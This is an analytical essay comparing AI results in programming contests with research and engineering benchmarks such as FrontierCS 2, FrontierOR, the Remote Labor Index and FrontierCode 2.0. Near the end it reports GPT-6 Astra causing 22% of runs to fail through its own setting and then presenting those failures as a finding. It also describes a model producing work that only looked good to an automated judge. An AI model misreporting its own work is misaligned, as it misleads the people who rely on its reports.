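IOI subtasks provide an intermediate amount of information. A problem with five subtasks, each marked pass or fail, has up to 32 possible results instead of two. Ficek and colleagues think this explains why GenCorrect helped more at the IOI than at the ICPC. On the 2025 IOI problems, the larger model gained 158 of the 256 points still available after the first round, or 62%. On the ICPC problems, it solved an average of 0.6 of the three remaining problems, or 20%, and made no progress after the second round.

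The explanation is reasonable, but the remaining ICPC problems may have been too hard for the model. Running GenCorrect on the IOI problems with the subtask scores hidden would be a better test of the explanation.

The same difference affects training, because a model learns nothing from pass-or-fail marking when all its programs fail. Ficek and colleagues had a smaller model write 16 programs for each problem and rewarded only those that earned full marks. If 1% of its programs were correct, all 16 would fail about 85% of the time. This training raised the model's single-program score on the 2025 IOI problems only from 46.7% to 48.5%. However, exact problems are far more plentiful. The NVIDIA team collected 22,000 of them, while FrontierCS and ALE-Bench together have about 280 open-ended ones.

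In an exact-answer contest, a system can also build its own limited checker. On 21 November 2026, only one of 519 contestants in a Codeforces contest solved a problem about a two-player game. Five days later, testers gave the problem to three models, according to 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program after about 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon after about 15.5. The testers compared both programs with a brute-force program, which tries every possible move, and found no errors in 10,000 small cases.

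Claude Opus 5.5 tried to write a brute-force program to check its conjecture, but the testers had turned off its tools, so it stopped without a solution. Brute force can expose a wrong conjecture on small cases, and a correct one will also hold on large cases. In a heuristic contest, a system that knows the scoring rule can calculate its score on an input of any size, but brute force can find the best possible score only on very small inputs.

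## Open-ended tasks drawn from research and engineering

Contest organisers write problems that people can understand in minutes and make progress on within hours. Research and engineering problems rarely come in that form. A researcher usually inherits a large body of working code, has several conflicting goals, and has to improve on what other experts have built. An AI system that wins the AWTF may still be poor at such work. Several tests from 2026 give some idea of how well contest results carry over to it.

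### Deleting a paper's contribution

Mang and colleagues built FrontierCS 2, the successor to FrontierCS, from software that researchers had released with their papers. For almost every task, they deleted the code that implements the paper's main contribution and left the rest unchanged. An AI agent then has five hours to write a replacement that beats the original, which serves as the human reference.

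The 48 tasks cover 13 areas of computer science, from databases to robotics. The team made 47 of them from the code of 44 papers. The remaining task is an original code-breaking challenge.

During a run, the agent can submit a patch (a set of changes to the code) at any time, up to a limit of 3 to 100 submissions, depending on the task. After each submission, it receives a score on a development suite and the number of test cases that met each requirement. The agent then chooses one patch as its final answer, and the judging program runs that patch on a final suite, which includes cases the agent has never seen.

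A run passes only if the final patch meets the threshold for every metric, such as speed or accuracy, on every case in the final suite. If a task had 40 such requirements and an agent had an independent 98% chance of meeting each one, it would pass only 45% of the time. The research problems in the first FrontierCS gave partial credit instead.

### One task in full: faster video generation

One of the tasks comes from SVG-EAR, a method for speeding up AI models that generate video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. These models spend most of their time on attention, a calculation in which each small piece of the video draws information from every other piece. A video with 50,000 pieces would have 2.5 billion pairs to process.

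SVG-EAR sorts similar pieces into clusters. It does the full calculation for some pairs of clusters and estimates the rest, using each cluster's average in place of its members. The average is a good substitute when the members are nearly identical, such as patches of sky, but not when they vary. The method therefore does a fixed amount of full calculation, on the pairs where the predicted error of the estimate is largest.

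Mang and colleagues deleted the code for this kind of attention, including the three routines that average the clusters, choose the pairs and do the calculation. They left the names of the deleted functions and the code that calls them, so the agent could see roughly what was missing. The agent could edit only the files that had contained the deleted code. It had 15 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics chip, for its own experiments, and could submit up to 25 patches for scoring.

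To pass, a patch had to meet four requirements on every new video clip:

| Metric | What it measures | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time to generate the clip | At most 0.96 times the reference's |
| PSNR | Pixel-by-pixel accuracy | Within 0.25 decibels of the reference's |
| SSIM | Similarity of visual structure | Within 0.01 of the reference's |
| LPIPS | Visual difference, as estimated by a neural network | Within 0.005 of the reference's |

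A PSNR 0.25 decibels lower means about 6% more squared error, so the agent's code could lose very little image quality. It also had to run at least 4% faster than the authors' code, which would itself fail this requirement.

None of the 12 agents in the study passed. Most were faster than the reference on every clip, but none met all the image-quality requirements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came closest. It kept the authors' general design but measured the errors instead of predicting them. Every few steps, it did the exact calculation for a small sample, tested several budgets on it and used the smallest one that kept the error below a limit. It also corrected a bias in the cluster averages that the authors had left in.

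GPT-6 Astra's videos took less time to generate than the reference's on every clip and were, on average, closer to the result of full attention. The model failed only because the image quality of two clips fell slightly outside the limits. Several members of the FrontierCS 2 team, including Mang, also wrote the SVG-EAR paper, so they were setting the standard for beating their own work.

### How many tasks the agents passed

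In the original evaluation, each of the 12 agents attempted every task once. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. Every other agent passed fewer than half.

The leaderboard had grown to 20 models by December. In *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, Faisal (2026) lists 26 passes each for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 24 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 22 for GPT-6 Astra, and no more than 11 for any other model.

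The number for Gemini 4 Argon is hard to reconcile with the original evaluation, in which it passed at most 23 tasks. Google's service had refused to continue two of the model's runs, but even if both had passed, the total would have been only 25. Either the team repeated more than those two runs or changed something else, or the news report is wrong.

The ranking of the top models is uncertain. With 48 tasks and one run per task, the standard error of Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate is about seven percentage points, or three to four tasks. Mang and colleagues also calculate a capability index from each run's individual metrics and its overall margin over the reference. Faisal gives practically equal values for Claude Opus 5.5 (51.3), Gemini 4 Carbon (51.0) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (50.7).

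Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks in the original evaluation. The 11 other agents together passed only four of the 20 tasks it failed, and no agent passed the remaining 16.

Some of the 16 may still be within reach of the same agents. The statistical model behind the capability index includes a "run effect", which measures how much better or worse an agent does on a run than usual. Its standard deviation is about two logits, so a run one standard deviation better than usual has nearly eight times the odds of meeting a given requirement. This variation may come partly from luck and partly from an agent's particular strength or weakness on that task. The team could separate the two only by running each agent several times on the same task.

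According to Faisal, a full evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $1,000 in model fees and $400 in computing time, or roughly $29 per task. On small budgets, the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads, although Mang and colleagues have only a lower bound on its costs.

### What a pass leaves out

The team's clearest example of an original idea came from a task on private information retrieval, which lets a user look up a database entry without revealing to the server which one. In the published system, QuarterPIR, the server divides the database into groups and sends an extra value for each group with every reply. The user's program needs only one of these values, but asking for it alone would reveal where the previous lookup went.

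Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the extra values with two checksums. The user's program already knows which two groups can differ from its own records, so two checksums are enough to work out the missing value. Here is a simplified version with five groups, where only groups 2 and 5 can have changed:

1. The server sends the sum of the five values, and a second sum in which it has multiplied each value by its group number.
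2. The user's program compares these with its own sums and finds that the first is 7 higher and the second is 26 higher.
3. The only changes that fit are 3 in group 2 and 4 in group 5, since 3 + 4 = 7 and 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26.

The server sends two numbers regardless of the number of groups. Some disk arrays use the same construction to recover the data from two failed disks. According to Faisal, it made each lookup 27% smaller.

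Most agents passed the task, but no other passing run saved nearly as much. GPT-6.1 Sol saved much less and still earned a slightly higher final score. Mang and colleagues noticed Muse Wonder's idea only because they read the code. The pass rate counts that idea the same as a minor speed-up, which is a drawback for a benchmark meant to test whether agents can contribute to research.

A design can also pass despite losing a capability of the original. BBQ, another published system, is a circuit that decides which packet of data a network device sends next. Claude Opus 5.5 made it faster by moving counters from memory into registers, which the circuit can read immediately. This version passed and earned the highest final score, but it was the largest of the three that passed. It also cannot handle queues as large as those BBQ was designed for, so an engineer who needed them would still choose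 the original. Gemini 4 Argon's design also passed and stayed about the same size as the original.

Final scores can mislead in the other direction, because a run can score highly and still fail. In one task, an agent compresses the memory that a language model keeps of an article while it answers questions. Each article's score is the share of correct answers multiplied by a speed factor. This factor is 0.875 for an agent as fast as the reference and only about 0.917 for one ten times as fast, so accuracy counts far more than speed. Faisal writes that Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on a task with 24 test articles, apparently this one, but failed because of two of them. Across the benchmark, most runs that scored above the human reference still missed at least one threshold.

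### What the agents inherit from the authors

The agent works without internet access, so it cannot download the deleted code. The judging program runs in a separate environment and keeps the reference and the final tests hidden. These measures do not prevent a model from recalling code it saw in training. Nearly all the tasks use published code, the oldest from a 2008 paper, and Mang and colleagues do not report checking whether the models could recall it.

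Reproducing the original would not be enough to pass a task like SVG-EAR, where the patch has to be faster. But a model that had learned the paper's best idea in training could start from it and use all five hours to improve it. The team is keeping more than 100 further tasks private, so models can't be trained on them directly. If these tasks also come from published papers, a model could still have learned the methods in training.

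Even an agent that has never seen the paper benefits from its authors' work. They chose a question worth answering, found that it had a good answer, built the surrounding software and provided a way to measure success. As with old contest problems, the agent can also use newer techniques, and researchers may stop optimising their code once it demonstrates their idea. A pass shows that an agent can improve on a published system in an afternoon for the price of a few books, but not that it could have done the original research.

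However, Mang and colleagues do not mention requiring this time that the human solution already be well ahead of the best model's. The new pass rate is therefore a fairer comparison between agents and experts than the old gap in points.

### A commercial solver as the yardstick

*FrontierCS 2* is mostly about computer systems. *FrontierOR* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers operations research, the mathematical study of planning problems such as scheduling and routing. Its 180 tasks come from papers in the field's leading journals and conferences, and each has hidden tests that experts have checked.

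The model has to write an algorithm that competes with Gurobi, a commercial solver, on a large, realistic problem. A Gurobi user describes the problem in equations and inequalities, and the software searches for the best solution. It works on a wide range of problems but may be slow on large ones. A program written for one problem can take advantage of its structure. If all deliveries start from the same few depots, for example, the program might plan each depot's routes separately and then swap customers between depots.

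Kong and colleagues tested seven models. With one attempt, the strongest beat Gurobi on both solution quality and computing efficiency in 31% of cases. Coding agents that improved their programs through evolutionary search reached 50% on a selection of hard tasks. The two percentages cover different sets of tasks, so the difference between them does not measure how much the search helped.

The remaining 69% were not all clear defeats, since a program that found a better solution than Gurobi but took longer would also have missed the target. Researchers often publish a specialised algorithm because it outperforms a general solver, so a model could beat Gurobi and still be well behind the published method. The results date from May 2026 and do not cover the models that now lead FrontierCS 2.

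### Long runs and parallel attempts

*Frontier-Eng* (2026) uses an even weaker standard of comparison, since its main result is a model's average rank among the models tested. It has 47 engineering tasks, including charging a battery quickly without damaging it, designing a light but strong tower and planning the movements of a robot arm. Each task comes with a working program, which the model tries to improve over a fixed number of steps.

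In one task, a program controls the cooling, battery and computing jobs of a data centre. The starting program postpones no jobs, never uses the battery and provides only the minimum cooling. The score depends on the square root of the savings in carbon emissions and water, so a program that saves 4% of both earns 20 points and one that saves 16% earns 40. Each dropped job costs 5 points. The starting program does so little that almost any sensible plan would beat it, and beating it doesn't show how the model compares with an engineer who runs data centres.

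Nine models each had 100 steps per task. GPT-5.4 had the best average rank, 3.54, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63. GPT-5.4 came first on 24 tasks, including one tie, and last on eight. The developers tested GPT-5.4 twice and used the second result. Its average rank in the first test was 5.68, which would have put it in the lower part of the table. They did not retest all the other models, so the ranking is doubtful.

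More usefully, the study found that the chance of a step producing a new best program falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number, so steps 11 to 100 produce about as many improvements as steps 101 to 1,000. The improvements also get smaller, with the tenth about a tenth the size of the first.

New records would also become less frequent if the attempts were independent. If each of 100 attempts is equally likely to be the best, the last has a 1 in 100 chance of setting a new record. The fall in frequency therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is running out of ideas or learning from its earlier programs.

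*Frontier-Eng* also compares several shorter parallel searches with one long search, using the same total budget. Parallel searches saved time and produced a wider variety of programs, but long searches remained important for the improvements that were hardest to find. If every attempt had been independent, dividing the budget would have made no difference, because the best of 100 attempts is the same whether they come in one run or ten. The advantage of long runs is evidence that the models were building on their earlier work. It also suggests that the best-of-five scores in the first FrontierCS may poorly predict what the same computation could achieve in one continuous run.

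### Three months of preparation for an eight-hour contest

In ISUCON, a Japanese contest, entrants have eight hours to speed up a web service. An agent built on Claude Code won in 2026 without human help during the contest. Its owner had spent more than three months preparing the harness.

The win reflects the work of both the owner and the model, and the owner's part was done before the contest began. Claude Code is a general coding tool, and someone who started it on contest day with a one-line instruction might have finished much lower. If the service was new to everyone, the harness could not have contained the finished solution, so the agent still had to find what was slow and fix it. The owner could show more clearly how much each contributed by running the same model in an ordinary harness on the same service, then running a weaker model in the prepared harness.

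Human entrants prepare too, so three months of work before the contest is not unfair in itself. But a person's preparation helps only that person or team, while the harness's owner can copy it and run it on many services at once. The three months could be a good investment for a company with hundreds of slow services, but if it has only one, hiring an expert for a day might be cheaper.

### Where published methods are still ahead

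These tests compare AI systems with very different opponents:

| Test | Opponent | Conditions for the AI system | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCS 2 | Code released by a paper's authors | Five hours, with scores for each patch | Ahead on every requirement in 28 of 48 tasks |
| FrontierOR | Gurobi | One attempt | Better and faster in 31% of cases |
| Frontier-Eng | Other models | 100 steps | Average rank of 3.54 out of nine |
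| ISUCON 2026 | Contestants on the day | Eight hours, after three months of preparation | First place |

Only ISUCON involved people working to the same deadline. The people who wrote the code in FrontierCS 2 probably spent far longer than five hours on it, but they did so without knowing the thresholds that an agent would have to meet.

The same leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a higher success rate in a separate test. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that it beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. The agents had up to 12 hours and started with working programs, whereas those in FrontierCS 2 had five hours and a program with its most important part missing. Either difference, or a more lenient rule for winning, could have made the tasks easier.

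In the original evaluation, agents failed to beat the published code on a third of the FrontierCS 2 tasks. The three cases that Mang and colleagues describe in detail suggest that it is often easier for agents to improve speed alone than to do so while preserving the published code's other strengths, such as the quality of every video clip or support for very large queues.

In all four tests, people also decided what to improve and how to measure it. Lazar, Newman and colleagues (2026) argue that tests with narrow, checkable tasks leave out open-ended research, and that there is little evidence on whether agents can do such research in AI. Sending AI-written papers to peer reviewers is an obvious but imperfect alternative, because reviewers are overworked and their decisions depend partly on chance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) gives the short answer "No", based on early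 evidence from InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI.

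## What a gap in scores shows about a model's ability

In December 2025, experts' programs averaged 95 points on the algorithmic problems in FrontierCS, and the best model averaged 29. Seven months later, an OpenAI system finished ahead of 12 of the world's best heuristic programmers. The scores alone don't show that models lacked some ability in 2025, or that AI is now the better programmer.

Anyone who argues from low scores assumes that the models had a fair chance to show what they could do, that the gap would reappear on other problems, that a missing ability caused it, and that newer models still lack that ability. Anyone who argues from a victory assumes that the system had no special advantage, that it would win again, and that contests test most of what programmers do.

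### Conditions on each side

| Test | Entrant | Time | Tools and feedback | Computing and attempts | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCS, December 2025 | Model | 20 minutes | None | One program | – |
| | Expert | No set limit | No set limit | No set limit | – |
| ALE-Bench, single attempt | Model | One response, more after errors | Error messages | Up to five programs, until one worked | Under $1 |
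| ALE-Bench, with revision | Model | 4 hours | Scores on public inputs, no images | More than 100 programs for o4-mini-high | About $2 to $11 |
| ALE-Bench, lite set | ALE-Agent | 4 hours | The same, plus expert instructions | About 1,000 programs | $100 |
| Original AHC contests | Contestant | 3.5 to 367 hours | Scores, visualiser, live standings | About a dozen revisions in four hours | – |
| AWTF 2025, heuristic | OpenAI's system | 10 hours | Scores after submissions | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
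| | Finalist | 10 hours | Scores after submissions | At most about 120 submissions | – |
| AWTF 2026, heuristic | OpenAI's system | 2 days | Scores after submissions, small harness | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| | Finalist | 2 days | Scores after submissions | – | – |

The FrontierCS comparison is the most lopsided. Mang and colleagues left testing models with tools and repeated attempts for future work, so they compared a model's first draft with a program that an expert could keep improving indefinitely.

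In ALE-Bench, people and models each had advantages. The 40 original contests were open for about 4,250 hours in total, while a model that revised its programs for four hours per problem had at most 160. Even a contestant who worked only two hours a day on a ten-day contest would have spent five times as long on it as the model. People could also look at pictures of their program's output, whereas Imajuku and colleagues gave the models only text in this test. But the models had a server that could test a program on 50 inputs in about ten seconds, and they wrote far more programs than a person could.

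At the AWTF, the system and the finalists had the same number of hours. A contest could instead give both sides the same amount of money or the same number of programs. ALE-Agent's winning entry in AHC058 cost $1,300 for a four-hour contest, or $325 an hour. The largest budget on the ALE-Bench leaderboard is 16 responses, close to the dozen revisions that a person might manage in four hours. A company that wants a delivery plan by tomorrow will care most about time and cost, while a researcher who wants to know whether models have good ideas may care more about the number of attempts.

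### A model asked once and a system built on it

Ficek and colleagues trained two models for programming olympiads. The smaller one scored 291 points on the 2025 IOI problems with one program per problem, well below the gold medal threshold of 438.3. The same model scored 468, above the threshold, with GenCorrect, the harness that submits varied programs and returns their scores.

The two scores are useful for different purposes, and neither is the model's "real" ability. The lower one is a better guide for somebody who asks a chatbot for a program and uses whatever comes back, while the higher one is better for a company that can test hundreds of programs automatically, or for anyone judging what a determined user could achieve with the model.

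A low single-attempt score is weak evidence that a model cannot do something. The model may be able to implement a suitable method but have used another in that attempt, or its program may have contained a mistake that one test run would have exposed. But a system's win doesn't show that its underlying model reliably produces winning programs, because the harness may have discarded hundreds of poor ones.

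### Old problems with published solutions

Models may have seen published solutions to old AtCoder problems in training, but Imajuku and colleagues found no notable drop in performance on contests held after a model's training data ended.

The check for memorization could have missed a moderate effect. Suppose a model's performance varies by about 400 points from contest to contest, and that 30 of the 40 contests took place before its training data ended and 10 afterwards. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be 400 × √(1/30 + 1/10), or about 146 points, so a 200-point advantage from memory could easily go unnoticed.

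To check for copying, one of the researchers, an AHC organiser who knew the leading solutions, read all 12 programs that reached a performance of 2,000 or more after four hours of revision. None was close enough to a human program in style or logic to suggest plagiarism. This makes copying unlikely, but a model could still learn a method from an explanation and write its own code.

Both checks apply only to the models of early 2025. The newest of the 40 problems dates from April 2025, so a model trained in 2026 may have seen solutions to all of them. In that case, the set would contain no later contests for comparison.

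A new contest removes the doubt about remembered solutions. On the 2025 IOI problems, which were already public, the larger model that Ficek and colleagues trained beat the gold threshold by 64 points with GenCorrect. On the 2026 problems, which it attempted during the olympiad, it beat the threshold by 174 points. The team had improved the system in the meantime and given it more computing power, so the two margins are not directly comparable. Still, a system that depended on remembered solutions should have done worse on new problems.

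Studying old contests still helps in a new one, and there is no reason it shouldn't, since human finalists have also spent years learning simulated annealing and beam search from past problems.

### Forty problems or one final

Results also depend on which problems happen to be chosen. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of results.

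After four hours of revision per problem, o4-mini-high averaged a performance of 1,520 on ALE-Bench. About two-thirds of its results were below 1,600, but 5% were 2,400 or higher. A standard deviation of about 450 points roughly fits these results. Over 40 problems, the standard error would be 450/√40, or 71 points, and the 95% range for the average would run from about 1,380 to 1,660. Interpolating between the percentiles that Imajuku and colleagues report puts this range between the top 34% of contestants and about the top 15%.

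Under those conditions, the model was therefore almost certainly better than the average contestant, whose average performance was 1,260. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,352 and may not have been better than the average contestant. The lite set has only ten problems, so the standard error would double to about 142 points, and many differences between systems would be too small to interpret.

Imajuku and colleagues acknowledge that 40 problems is a small number but expect little variance, because luck at individual steps evens out over a long session. This may be true of repeated runs on the same problem, but it doesn't remove the differences between problems, which were large for o4-mini-high. They argue more convincingly that contestants and organisers already trust ratings based on far fewer contests. The 40 problems also come from the 49 rated contests held by then, so they are a good record of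 how a model would have done in the series up to that date, though its performance in future contests is less certain.

Sampling error hardly matters for FrontierCS. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 29 points over its 107 problems, 66 points below the reference solutions. The standard error of that average is at most 4.4 points, which it would reach if every score were either 0 or 100. But the reviewers accepted only problems on which the expert was clearly ahead, and collecting more problems under the same rule would not correct that bias.

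A single final is weak evidence of how often a system would win. If a system has probability p of winning each final, it wins n in a row with probability pⁿ. At the usual 5% level, one win is compatible with a p as low as 5%. Five straight wins would raise that lower limit to 55%, and ten would raise it to 74%. A system would need 59 straight wins to show at the same level that it wins at least 95% of finals, and AtCoder holds one final a year.

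This calculation understates the evidence from the 2026 result because it counts the win but ignores the margin. The wide margin is good evidence that the system was stronger than the finalists on that problem, but much weaker evidence of how it would do on a very different one.

### The missing "key ingredients"

Mang and colleagues concluded in December 2025 that reasoning models were "still missing key ingredients" for solving truly open-ended problems in computer science. They cited the gap with experts, the diminishing returns from longer reasoning, and the models' tendency to settle for an algorithm that worked but was clearly not very good.

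One of their examples is a small version of Permutation Guess, in which the program must find a hidden order of four numbers. The order was 1, 4, 3, 2. A guess may repeat numbers, and the judge replies with the number of correct positions. The expert's program needed four guesses before submitting its answer:

| Guess | Correct positions | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 is in the first half and 2 in the second |
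| 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0 | 4 is in the first half and 3 in the second |
| 1, 4, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 comes first and 4 second |
| 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0 | 3 is not last, so it comes third and 2 last |

GPT-5's program made 11 guesses. It guessed 3, 2, 3, 3 three times and repeated two other guesses once each. The judge always gives the same reply to the same guess, so four of the 11 guesses could not provide new information.

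This is a good example of a program that works but is badly designed, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 lacked something essential to open-ended problem solving. GPT-5 had no opportunity to print the list of guesses, where anyone would notice the repeats. In the treasure problem, it chose a sensible method even without feedback. Its program filled the bag greedily and then used branch and bound, a search that skips groups of answers that cannot beat the best one found so far. The program earned points on every test case.

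The AdaEvolve experiment tests this more directly. Feedback and repeated attempts closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-5 and the reference solutions, and the most useful part of the system was asking a language model for a different method when progress stalled. Language models could therefore supply some of the strategic judgement they had seemed to lack, once a harness prompted them to reconsider.

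ALE-Agent won AHC058 on 14 December 2025, four days before the date on the FrontierCS paper. One of its two models was a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, the model that scored highest on the algorithmic track, with 29 points. Sakana AI staff had spent months building the harness, so they may have supplied what the model lacked. This explanation fits OpenAI's 2026 system less well, because that system had only a small harness.

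Mang and colleagues did not specify the ingredients, which makes their claim hard to test. The evidence supports it if they meant that models of the time, given only one attempt, often chose a poor approach and failed to notice. The later contests are strong evidence against the broader reading, that language models needed some fundamentally different technique to reach expert level on open-ended problems. OpenAI may have found something important in training between 2025 and 2026, but it has not published enough for outsiders to tell.

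### Old results in new papers

In May 2026, He and colleagues wrote in the introduction to their FrontierSmith paper that leading models "still trail average human participants in heuristic contests". They cited ALE-Bench, which was then 11 months old.

Even in ALE-Bench, the statement was true of single attempts but not of o4-mini-high when it revised its work for four hours. ALE-Agent had also won a live contest by the time He and colleagues wrote their introduction.

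They also quoted the FrontierCS scores from December 2025, 95.41 for experts and 29.37 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, and said the benchmark had about 240 problems. Those scores came from the original version, which had 156. On the larger version, the gap was 54 points instead of 66.

He et al. attribute the gap to a shortage of open-ended training problems. Their training experiment supports this for two fairly small models. But GPT-5 improved greatly with feedback and search, without any new training, so a shortage of problems cannot be the whole explanation.

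It is easy to mistake a dated result for a general fact about models. The scores in a paper stay fixed after publication, while new models appear every few months, and researchers may not have tested them under the same conditions. Wording such as "models trail people" also hides the limits of a result, which are clear in "o3 trailed the average contestant in June 2025 with one attempt."

### Freelance projects

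Even recent contest results may not carry over to ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs, tests AI agents on real freelance jobs in areas such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The main score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

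The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The model table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, lists 41.3% for that model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the standard error of Fable 5.2's score is about 3.2 percentage points, so its lead is much too large to be due to chance. The other two models scored about the same.

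This benchmark's old best score of 2.5% is also still being cited, as in a reader's comment on an Epoch AI article on 8 November 2026.

GPT-6 Astra has perfect scores on recent olympiad problems but fell short of professionals on almost four-fifths of the freelance projects. This does not make it a poor programmer, because an AWTF finalist would probably also do badly on some of the projects, such as making a 3D model of an engagement ring or an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The RLI compares AI with a different specialist on each project, which is a reasonable test of how much freelance work it could take over but a poor test of programming.

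The index shows how much AI systems in contests benefit from fast, accurate scoring. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its acceptance rate matched that of human evaluators on older models. On newer models, it accepted far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while people accepted 6.25%. At least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted were therefore not good enough. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was malformed.

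A harness that generated hundreds of versions and kept the one the judge rated highest would often select work that only looked good. In a heuristic contest, however, a program that scores higher on enough fresh inputs is almost always better. On the freelance projects, a separate AI critic reviewed each draft and sent it back for revision. This feedback still helped, but the gains depended on what the critic could detect.

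In the July results, the time a job took professionals was also a poor guide to its difficulty for models, which did no worse on longer projects. They could finish some digital art and coding in minutes but struggled to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Winning a two-day contest therefore doesn't mean that an AI system can do any job that takes a person two days.

### Code that somebody has to maintain

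Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) offers a closer comparison with programming work. It tests whether the maintainers of a software project could accept an agent's code. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the marking criteria, including some blocking criteria. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero.

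Contest problems and many coding benchmarks state exactly what the program must do. Cognition gives an example from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a faster version of part of a software library. The instructions list what the agent can leave out, mention an edge case in which Python treats 1 and True as equal, and require a speed-up of at least 5,000 times. FrontierCode 2.0 leaves more for the agent to infer. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should fix both. It should also reuse existing code where it can, follow the project's conventions and write tests that would catch real mistakes.

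In an AHC contest, nobody has to read or extend the winning program afterwards. Its author loses no points for writing thousands of lines that no one else understands.

| Model | Recent olympiad problems | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 26.3% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were tied on the olympiad problems but 16.5 points apart on FrontierCode 2.0. This is probably both because the olympiad problems had become too easy to separate the two models and because production code requires skills that olympiads don't test.

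The FrontierCode scores also need some caution. Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent, and has a commercial interest in how people judge such tools. A score of 45% is a weighted average over the criteria, so it doesn't mean maintainers could accept 45% of the solutions. The benchmark's standard may also be higher than human contributors usually meet. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally adopted, partly because reviewers found subtle faults in the adopted code. An experienced engineer might also score well below 100%.

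Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

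Hong and colleagues call the tasks that required judgement "open-ended", but the term means something different in ALE-Bench and FrontierCS. A heuristic contest has no known best answer, but its scoring formula defines exactly what counts as better. In Epoch's tasks, part of the work was deciding what a good result would be. Success in heuristic contests is weak evidence of that kind of judgement, which newer models still found difficult. Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard the institute applies to its employees.
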